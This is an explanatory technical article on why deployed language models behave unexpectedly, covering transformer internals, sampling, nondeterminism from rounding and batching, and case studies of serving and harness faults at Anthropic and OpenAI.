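# Explaining unexpected behaviour in deployed language models by their architecture

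## What happens between a prompt and a chatbot's answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with other software around them. A serving system is the hardware and software that run the trained model for many users at once, and a harness supplies the model with instructions, tools and the conversation history. Chatbots write working code and solve contest mathematics problems, but they also miscount the letters in a word, overlook a fact halfway through a long document, or give two different answers to the same prompt. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that creators and users keep discovering behaviours they were unaware of, some of them harmful, years after a model's training.

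The cause of an unexpected behaviour lies in the steps from prompt to answer or in the model's training. The steps are easiest to follow in a model that anyone can download and inspect, such as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how it works. The example prompt here is "What is 2 + 2?"

### The harness and the tokeniser

Before passing that question to the model, the harness wraps it in harmony, the format OpenAI used in training. One marker opens the message, the word "user" gives the author's role, a second marker separates this header from the text, and a third closes the message. The harness then opens another message under the role "assistant" and leaves it empty. The model's only task is to continue this transcript. OpenAI warns in its guide to harmony that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the format.

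A good deal of text usually comes before the user's question. In harmony, a system message gives the model's identity, the date, the end of its training data and the level of reasoning effort, and a developer message gives the application builder's instructions. Claude's apps also open every conversation with a system prompt, but according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to it do not apply to the API (the interface for other software). So two people can send the same words to the same model and get answers in different styles. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found new instructions against reproducing lyrics and against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". He also asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the new prompt omits, and its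 reply described further blocks of instructions for tools, memory and search. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence for the details, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that some chats use versions it does not publish.

Next the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, fixed pieces that are often parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary. A procedure called byte pair encoding builds the 201,088 entries in gpt-oss's vocabulary by joining characters that often occur together. OpenAI's guide prints a sample output as token numbers, and that output repeats the question "What is 2 + 2". Matching the numbers to the text gives seven tokens: 4827 for "What", 382 for "is" with the space before it, 220 for a lone space, 17 for "2", 659 for the plus sign with the space before it, then 220 and 17 again. Each of the harness's markers is also a single token, with a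 number just above 200,000. From this point on the model works only with the numbers, and the number 4827 does not show that "What" has four letters.

### Embeddings and attention

Each token number selects one row of a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) with 2,880 entries in gpt-oss-120b. The vectors then pass through 36 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

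Attention in this form goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, the design behind gpt-oss and most chatbots. Their formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

- **Q**, the queries, has one row for each position. The model gets the row by multiplying the position's current vector by a matrix of learned numbers.
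- **K** and **V**, the keys and the values, come from the same vectors by way of two other learned matrices.
- **QKᵀ** is a table of scores, one for every pair of positions. Each score is a dot product: multiply a query and a key entry by entry and add up the results. The score is high when the two vectors point the same way. (The raised T only means that K lies on its side so that the multiplication works.)
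- **dₖ** is the length of a query or key vector. It is 64 in the original transformer and in gpt-oss, so the formula divides every score by 8.
- **softmax** raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
- The last multiplication, by **V**, takes the average of the values with those weights. The result is what the position has drawn from the others.

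Dividing by √dₖ keeps the spread of the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, the number of entries in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where training can hardly adjust the weights.

A language model also needs a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Before the softmax, the model sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity. This gives them a weight of exactly zero, because e to the power of minus infinity is zero. The vector for the first "2" in the question therefore cannot depend on the plus sign after it. Only the end of the transcript, where the answer begins, can draw on the whole question.

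The attention formula does not include a token's position. Reordering the earlier tokens would not change the average that a single attention step gives the last position, so "What is 7 − 2?" and "What is 2 − 7?" would produce the same result. Positional encoding fixes this. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to the embeddings, while gpt-oss uses RoPE, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position.

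Every layer of gpt-oss-120b runs attention 64 times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned query matrix. To save memory, the 64 heads share eight sets of keys and values. The layers alternate between letting a position attend only within a window of 128 tokens and letting it attend back through up to 131,072. OpenAI also added a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on the tokens can add up to less than one, and a head can give every token almost no weight.

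Each layer's output is added to the vector the layer received, through a residual connection, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers communicate. A layer's output stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Later layers can recover information about a token only from what remains in this sum or from the vectors at other positions.

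The feed-forward part of gpt-oss-120b is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 128 small networks, and a learned router picks four of them for each token and blends their outputs. These blocks hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters (its learned numbers), but only about 5.1 billion parameters are used for any one token. OpenAI also stores the experts' weights at roughly 4.25 bits each, which lets the model fit on a single 80 GB graphics chip. Both the routing and the low-precision weights are part of how the model computes, so they too can affect what it writes.

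### From logits to a token

After the last layer, a second large table turns the vector at the final position into 201,088 logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax converts them into probabilities, after a division by the temperature t:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, exp raises e to a power, as in attention, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to about 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.51 at temperature 2. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so by convention the software always picks the token with the highest logit.

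A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to add up to one. With p at 0.9 in the example, the model keeps the first two tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.91, and removes the third. It then draws the first token about 73% of the time and the second about 27%.

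Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced top-p, which they called nucleus sampling, because both obvious ways of choosing a token had failed. They generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with about 760 million parameters. When they searched for the most probable continuation of a story about unicorns, the text kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they sampled from the full distribution, it drifted into nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attributed the nonsense to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. Of the methods they compared, nucleus sampling produced text whose probability under the model was closest to that of human writing. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case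 of Neural Text Degeneration*, later supplied a theoretical reason by proving that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a non-zero probability in the true distribution that the model approximates.

The drawn token is added to the end of the transcript, and the model computes the next one from the longer text. OpenAI's sample output for "What is 2 + 2?" takes 36 of these steps. Most of them produce markers and a short piece of reasoning in a channel that OpenAI tells developers not to show to users. The visible answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", takes eight steps, and a stop marker ends the output. Before the user's next question, the harness should normally delete the reasoning and keep only the answer. If the user then asks how the model reached its result, the reply cannot draw on the original reasoning, because that text is no longer in the input.

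### What counts as unexpected, and what would explain it

A behaviour is unexpected when users or developers did not predict it from what the model otherwise does well. With high reasoning effort and no tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils, and 14.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Missing one of the expert questions is an ordinary failure for this model, but getting 2 + 2 wrong would be unexpected, because people assume that anyone who can do contest mathematics can add. Unexpected behaviour need not be wrong. Most users would be surprised to get two different but equally good answers to one prompt at temperature zero.

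An architectural explanation derives a behaviour from how the model is built or computed, rather than from what it was trained on. For example, when a user pastes in a long report and then asks a question about it, the causal mask prevents the model's vectors for the report from depending on the question, because the question comes later. The answer therefore has to draw on vectors computed without regard to the question. This applies to any model with a causal mask, whatever its training data, and it suggests testing whether the answers change when the question comes first. It can't be used to predict how much they will change, because that depends on the learned weights, and most architectural explanations leave a gap of this kind.

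Unexpected behaviour has three other kinds of explanation besides architecture. The first is a fault in the serving system or harness, where the software does not carry out the computation its developers intended. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a test case in which a library upgrade makes a Llama 2 model answer a question about the capital of France with "France France France...". The second is training. OpenAI attributes the ChatGPT-like personality of gpt-oss to its use of similar reinforcement learning (training by reward). The third is an emergent property. Some writers use this term for a property of the whole that is not evident from its parts, and others use it for one that appears abruptly with scale or training.

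A property can be emergent in the first sense and also have an architectural explanation. In small models made only of attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads", which explain how a model picks up a pattern from its prompt. These heads developed only in models with at least two layers.

### The order of diagnosis

Diagnosis goes from the cheap checks to the expensive ones.

1. **Reproduce the behaviour.** Record the exact input after the harness has done its work, the temperature, top-p and the software versions, and run it again.
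2. **Rule out a fault** in the serving system and the harness, for instance by running the same tokens through a different implementation of the same model.
3. **Test mechanisms inside the model.** Change the suspected part, or the input that it acts on, and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.
4. **Look to training and emergence**, by comparing models that differ in their data, their training stage or their size.

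Tracing an error in the serving software costs far less than testing whether training caused the behaviour. *Ekka* (2026) describes an automated system that traced 17 silent errors, which give wrong output without a crash, in the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang, at an average of about $30 a case. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Researchers who suspect the training data usually work with smaller models, but they still have to do some training.

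The order also matters because an experiment on a model's internals assumes that the software is computing the model correctly. If it is not, the experiment will explain the software fault instead of the model's behaviour. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classifies 102 bugs that changed the tokens a model produced. Of these, 37 gave garbled characters, 20 meaningless text, 17 output that varied even with randomness switched off, 15 answers of the wrong length and 13 repetition. Any of these could look like a flaw in the model. The figures come from reports that people had already filed as bugs, so they do not show what share of odd behaviour in general is due to software faults.

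The symptom gives a first hint about the cause. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source models, traces 34.6% of crashes to software dependencies and incompatibilities, and 17.2% of cases where the program kept running but gave wrong results to defects in the tokeniser and text processing. In *Beyond Microservices* (2026), researchers injected faults into a language-model serving system and found that diagnostic tools built for ordinary web services sometimes blamed the wrong component or missed the fault, so a clean report from such a tool is weak evidence that the servers are sound.

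*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a tool that checks every run from the outside, then replays only the suspicious requests to confirm them. It compares the probabilities of the tokens where the two runs diverge. If the two tokens were nearly tied, the tool classifies the difference as harmless rounding, but it treats a large gap as a sign of a real fault in serving.

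*A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) also starts by describing and localising a failure before looking for its root cause. When only the model's outward behaviour can be observed, it helps to separate data problems from architectural ones by adding the evaluation questions to the training set, retraining the model, and asking the questions again. If the model still fails, missing data is an unlikely cause and a limit of the architecture becomes more plausible. A success is harder to interpret because the model may have memorised the answers.

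## Making the behaviour happen again, and why identical prompts give different answers

Reproducing the behaviour comes first in the order of diagnosis. A screenshot is a poor start, because it shows one answer and leaves out the system prompt, the settings and all the ordinary answers that the same prompt may have produced. Anyone who wants to trace an odd output should do four things:

1. Save the whole input, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, conversation history and anything else the harness inserts, such as the date. With a locally run model, save the token numbers too.
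2. Save the exact model version, temperature, top-p, random seed, reasoning effort and length limit. On a local machine, add the serving program and its version, the number format, the type of graphics chip (GPU) and the batch size, which is the number of requests that the GPU processes together.
3. Repeat the prompt in fresh sessions, with any memory feature off. In the old session the odd answer is part of the transcript, so it affects the next answer.
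4. Decide what counts as the odd behaviour before reading the new answers, then report how many runs showed it and how many runs there were.

The serving program alone can change a model's results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on several serving programs, with the same prompts, temperature zero and one request at a time. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with Hugging Face's transformers library and 61.9% with Ollama. They traced such gaps partly to default settings, which a user can correct, and partly to rounding.

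Users can't always switch off the random draw. According to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on how many tokens enter the draw). *anthropic_utils*, from the documentation of the programming library Griptape, applies the same rule to every later Opus release and to Sonnet from version 5.0. Some variation between runs is normal with these models, and the only way to learn how common an odd answer is would be to run the prompt many times and count.

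### How many runs it takes

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must fall to 5%, which gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a rate of 0.8% at least once, you need −2.996 / −0.00803, or about 373 runs. Twenty runs would reveal it only 15% of the time. A behaviour with a rate of 10% needs 29 runs, and one with a rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000. For small rates, 3 divided by the rate is close enough.

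The same formula applies when a test finds nothing. If a developer changes the system prompt and sees nothing odd in 20 runs, the behaviour could still occur in up to about 14% of runs. A measured rate is also uncertain. Eight cases in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 1.6%, and at 0.4% a second person would need about 750 runs to have the same 95% chance of seeing the behaviour.

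At temperature zero, repeated runs may not be independent. The same prompt sent 373 times to an otherwise idle machine may get the same answer every time, even though a busy server would sometimes give a different one. Runs should therefore cover both busy and quiet hours.

### Why the order of addition matters

At temperature zero, identical logits would always give identical answers, so *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates variation in the logits from variation in the random draw. Fixing the seed makes the draw repeatable but not the logits, which can change because computers round when they add.

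A floating-point number, the usual computer format for fractions, keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Language models often run in a format called BF16, which uses 16 bits per number and can represent values just above 1 only in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*)

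- Start with 1 and add 0.0016. The result is less than half a step above 1, so it rounds back to 1. Adding 0.0027 also rounds back to 1.
- Add the two small numbers first. Their sum is 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives a result that rounds up to about 1.0078.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result for these numbers. Longer sums leave more room for the results to differ. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model computes sums of hundreds or thousands of products at every layer.

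### Why random thread timing is not the cause

A popular explanation for why identical prompts give different answers is that a GPU runs many threads at once, which finish in an unpredictable order, and each adds its part to the total as it finishes. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their sentence about "multiple threads" as an example of the account it disputes.

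Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, multiplied the same two large matrices in BF16 on a GPU 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit, contrary to the account above, which implies that they should differ slightly each time. Adding in order of arrival requires an operation called the atomic add, which lets the GPU's cores add to a shared total whenever they are ready. The company found that a model's forward pass, the computation from tokens to logits, normally contains no atomic adds. Each core computes whole sums by itself, or the software splits a sum into fixed pieces and combines them in a fixed order.

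*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also reports that forward passes use no atomic additions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes one way of splitting a matrix multiplication that does use them, so the claim depends on the software library, but that paper also reports that repeated runs on a single GPU typically match. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) made the most direct check on whole models in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, running every test sequence twice, alone each time. The highest-scoring token never changed between the two runs in any valid experiment. Their models were small, but random timing should have affected those too.

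### How server load changes the answer

A server saves time by processing requests from several users in one batch. The batch size sets the shape of the matrices, and the GPU's software uses that shape to choose how to multiply them. When there are many rows, each core can compute complete sums for some of them. When there are few, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. That changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

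A computation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on how many other requests share the batch. Standard GPU software is not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. In exact arithmetic they would be identical. The example exaggerates the effect because the products reach a million and largely cancel out.

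The server gives the same output every time it processes the same batch of requests. But users can't see or control the load, so to them the answer appears to vary at random. The variation comes only from how the work is divided up, not from other people's text leaking into the answer. The same effect can occur on CPUs and Google's TPU chips.

Caching can also change the order of addition. Servers store the keys and values of text they have already processed to avoid recomputing them. Suppose attention sums its terms in blocks of 32 tokens. An uncached 128-token prompt fills four blocks. If 80 tokens are already in the cache and 48 are new, some software handles the two parts separately and uses five blocks. The second of two identical requests can therefore get slightly different logits from the first, even on a quiet server.

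### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with each answer 1,000 tokens long. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, which ended partway through the sentence about Feynman's birth, after "May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", which is the 0.8% rate in the calculation above. The other differences arose later.

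The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant versions, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The model's weights, the prompt and the temperature had not changed, which is strong evidence that batching had caused the variation, at least on this system.

The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for a similar mode in the serving program SGLang. LMSYS also ran one prompt 50 times at varying batch sizes, and got three or four different answers in normal mode and one in the repeatable mode. LMSYS recommends the repeatable mode mainly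 for debugging and reproducibility.

On a shared server, one user's request for repeatability can slow everyone down. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests on SGLang, and about 415 when one of the 11 required a repeatable answer. Their system generates text at full speed, recomputes it in pieces of a fixed size, and discards any tokens that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the batch at a fixed shape. In its tests, Gond and colleagues' method was slower than CoRun when every request had to be repeatable, as in model evaluation.

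### How one rounding difference spreads

Rounding changes a logit only slightly, so it can change the chosen token only when the top two logits are nearly tied. For example, in one run by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have". Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked 32,640 positions in a small model and found that batching changed the top token at 62 of them. At all 62, the gap between the top two logits was below 0.05, though only 4.3% of positions had a gap that small.

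*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that batching changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of positions across five models. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems was 0.48%. If every position had that chance independently, 38% of 100-token answers and 99% of 1,000-token answers would change somewhere. Real changes are less evenly spread, as the 102 identical tokens in the Feynman answers show. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also reports that, across thousands of fixed-seed answers from OpenAI's API, the differences were concentrated at a few token positions.

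Once two runs of the same prompt differ by one token, they are continuing different texts. Gond and colleagues compared answers from a busy server with answers the same model produced one request at a time. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost nothing matched after the first difference.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models at temperature zero in 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The most affected model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model (one that writes a long chain of thought before it answers). On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For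 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. Some of the difference in length variation arises because the test let reasoning models write 16 times as much.

The 9.15-point spread amounts to only about three problems, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although over 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. Most of the changes in wording did not affect whether the final answer was right.

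Chu and colleagues compared the stored keys and values from batched runs with those from a repeatable reference run. The error stayed flat until the first changed token and then jumped, by a factor of 41 for the keys in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This contradicts Yuan and colleagues, who say that small errors "accumulate during the token generation process". The chains of thought seem to separate at a single near-tie between candidate tokens, and long answers diverge more often because they contain more near-ties.

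More precise arithmetic makes these forks rarer. Yuan and colleagues proposed storing a model's weights in BF16 and doing the arithmetic in FP32, which reduced the share of diverging answers to below 3.4%. Cooper and colleagues then tested this with three models on three types of Nvidia GPU. In ordinary BF16, at least one pair of GPU types produced different texts for between 31% and 100% of problems. Even on a single GPU, changing the make-up of the batch altered 6% to 25% of answers in ten of their twelve combinations of model and test. FP32 arithmetic reduced the differences between GPU types to about 0.5% or less. When they also fixed the order of addition in the main matrix multiplications, only one problem still differed, because of attention code they had not changed.

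### What the pattern of variation suggests

| What repeated runs show | Likely source | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary at temperature 1 but agree at zero | The random draw | Fix the seed, or count over many runs |
| Runs agree for many tokens, then split between two plausible words | Rounding at a near-tie | Compare the top two logits at the split, and run the prompt alone twice |
| One machine always gives one answer and another machine a different one | GPU type, serving program or number format | Change one of these at a time |
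| Answers change with the date or the user's account | A different input | Compare the saved token numbers |
| Runs split where the model had a clear favourite, or the text is garbled | A fault in the serving system | Run the same tokens through other software |
| The odd answer appears in nearly every run on every machine | The model itself | Test mechanisms inside the model |

If answers to identical prompts split at a point where one token was much more likely than the rest, there is reason to suspect a fault, but the split doesn't prove one. In one of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, about 10% of the splits led to a token outside the 50 most likely.

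Testing a single input length or batch size is not enough to rule out batch effects. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a small Qwen model gave exactly the same scores at every batch size they tried when the input was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed more than half of the gaps between the top two logits, while a batch of 32 changed none. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same answer alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but a different one in a batch of 8.

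False alarms usually start with a comparison between two single runs. A developer edits a prompt, gets a different answer at temperature zero and attributes the change to the edit, though the old prompt might also have given a different answer an hour later. Counting how often the behaviour appears over many runs helps, but counts also vary by chance. Suppose the behaviour appears in 8 of 1,000 runs before an update and 3 of 1,000 after it. If the update did nothing, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than one time in five. A developer who compares 20 unaffected behaviours, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, has a 64% chance of at least one.

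Apparent noise can also have a simple cause. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the Llama 3.2 template puts the current date into the system prompt. When a set of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different answers on different GPUs. The hardware was not responsible, and using the same date throughout removed the problem.

To avoid both errors, a tester should first compare the old setup with itself, under the same load and on the same kind of input, to see how much it varies. A difference between the old and new setups is evidence of a change only if it is larger than that variation. Smaller changes take more text to detect. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking whether a provider is running a model as agreed, needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed or 4-bit weights. For subtler changes, such as storing the cached keys and values at lower precision, it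 typically needed 1,000 to 5,000.

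## Checking for faults in the servers and the surrounding software

A model's weights are a file of numbers. The file is the same on Monday and on Friday, and the same on Amazon's computers and on Google's. If an odd behaviour appears only on certain days or through one route, the cause is probably in the servers or the harness, unless the company has replaced the model without announcing it. Four comparisons help to find out:

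- Send the same prompts through the chat app, the company's own API and a cloud service that resells the model. A behaviour that appears only in the app probably comes from the harness. If two APIs for the same model differ, suspect the servers.
- Repeat prompts from before the trouble began, with the same settings. A sudden rise on one day suggests an update on or just before that day.
- For an open-weight model, try several of the companies that host it.
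- Run the published weights on a machine you control, and give them the same token numbers. A behaviour that persists there probably belongs to the model.

Each of these compares rates over many runs, not single answers.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones, and it began investigating only late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the three separate faults its engineers found, which overlapped in time.

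| Fault | Models | Routes | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Mostly Anthropic's own platform; at most 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI | From 5 August; fix from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Stray characters in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Claude API only | 25 August to 2 September |
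| Likeliest token missing | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Claude API only | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both); rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The misrouting began while Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. The servers for that version received some ordinary short requests, at first about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, increased the number. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message.

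The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's request went to the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other. Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long inputs gave worse answers to short ones.

The stray characters came from a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The same models did not have the problem on Bedrock or Vertex AI, so comparing the services would have helped rule out the model's multilingual training, which someone who saw only the Thai greeting might reasonably have blamed.

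### How rounding can remove the likeliest token

The missing-token fault has a longer history, which starts with rounding. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The cause was mixed precision, meaning that different steps of one calculation used different number formats:

1. The model computes the probabilities of the next token in BF16.
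2. The TPU's vector processor works in the finer FP32 format. To save time, the compiler (the program that translates the code into chip instructions) may leave some operations in FP32.
3. Two operations that should see the same probability now see slightly different ones, so they can disagree about which token is the likeliest.
4. When the software combines their results, the likeliest token can disappear.

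In a simplified example with invented numbers, the most likely token has a probability of 0.7020 in FP32. BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1, so in that format the probability rounds to 0.7031. At temperature zero, one operation uses this rounded value as the cutoff. Another operation then removes every token whose FP32 probability is below the cutoff, including the most likely token.

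Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a different fault. The software used an operation called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens quickly. This operation is designed to allow mistakes among the least likely tokens it returns, which hardly matter. But a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, and the workaround had been hiding the problem. This bug caused the missing tokens in August 2025, while mixed precision had caused those in 2024.

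The top-k bug was hard to catch. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary CPUs. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation and moved more of the calculation to FP32, which slowed it slightly. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but, as a precaution, removed from that model the code change that had triggered the bug in others.

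### Why the evaluations missed all three

Before an update, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, engineers try the model by hand, and a small group of users gets the new version early. These checks did not catch the faults, partly because, according to Anthropic, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If Claude still reaches the right answer, a Thai word in the middle of its working does not lower its score on a benchmark that marks only the final answer.

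Random variation in test scores also hides rare faults. If a model answers 80% of 500 test questions correctly, chance alone moves its score by about 1.8 percentage points from one set of 500 questions to another. Misrouting 0.8% of requests could lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted answer were wrong. The fault might have been detectable in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, but only by a test that ran during that hour and went through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems, and that it has developed tests that distinguish working from broken software more reliably.

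Privacy rules also made the faults harder to diagnose by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with a load-balancing change that looked routine.

### A changed harness around an unchanged model

In spring 2026 users complained about Claude again, mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the surrounding software. This time the model, its servers and the API were working properly.

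On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was only slightly worse and much faster on most tasks. Users found Claude Code less intelligent after the change, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company restored high effort as the default on 7 April. The change was deliberate, not a bug, but to users it looked the same as a worse model.

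The change of 26 March did contain a bug. Claude Code, unlike the gpt-oss harness, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the transcript, so the model can see why it made an earlier edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, but Claude Code cleared it on every later turn, sometimes in the middle of a task. The model kept working without a record of why it had started, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Requests also could no longer reuse the stored copy of earlier text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

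On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After the complaints, the company removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A 3% difference on a single evaluation could be partly chance, though the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

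Ordinary testing was unlikely to catch the reasoning bug because it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and many employees were using a different build from the public one. Even when staff tested the public build, an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions. Human and automated code review also missed it, and finding the cause took more than a week. The quickest check from outside would have been to send the same task to the API with high effort and the full reasoning history. Good answers there would have meant that the fault was in Claude Code.

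### Gibberish from ChatGPT and Grok

Some faults are obvious. On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with invented words and incomplete sentences, and Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reports that the problem continued into the next day. Seven minutes after announcing an investigation, OpenAI said it had identified the problem, and about seven and a half hours later it said ChatGPT was working normally.

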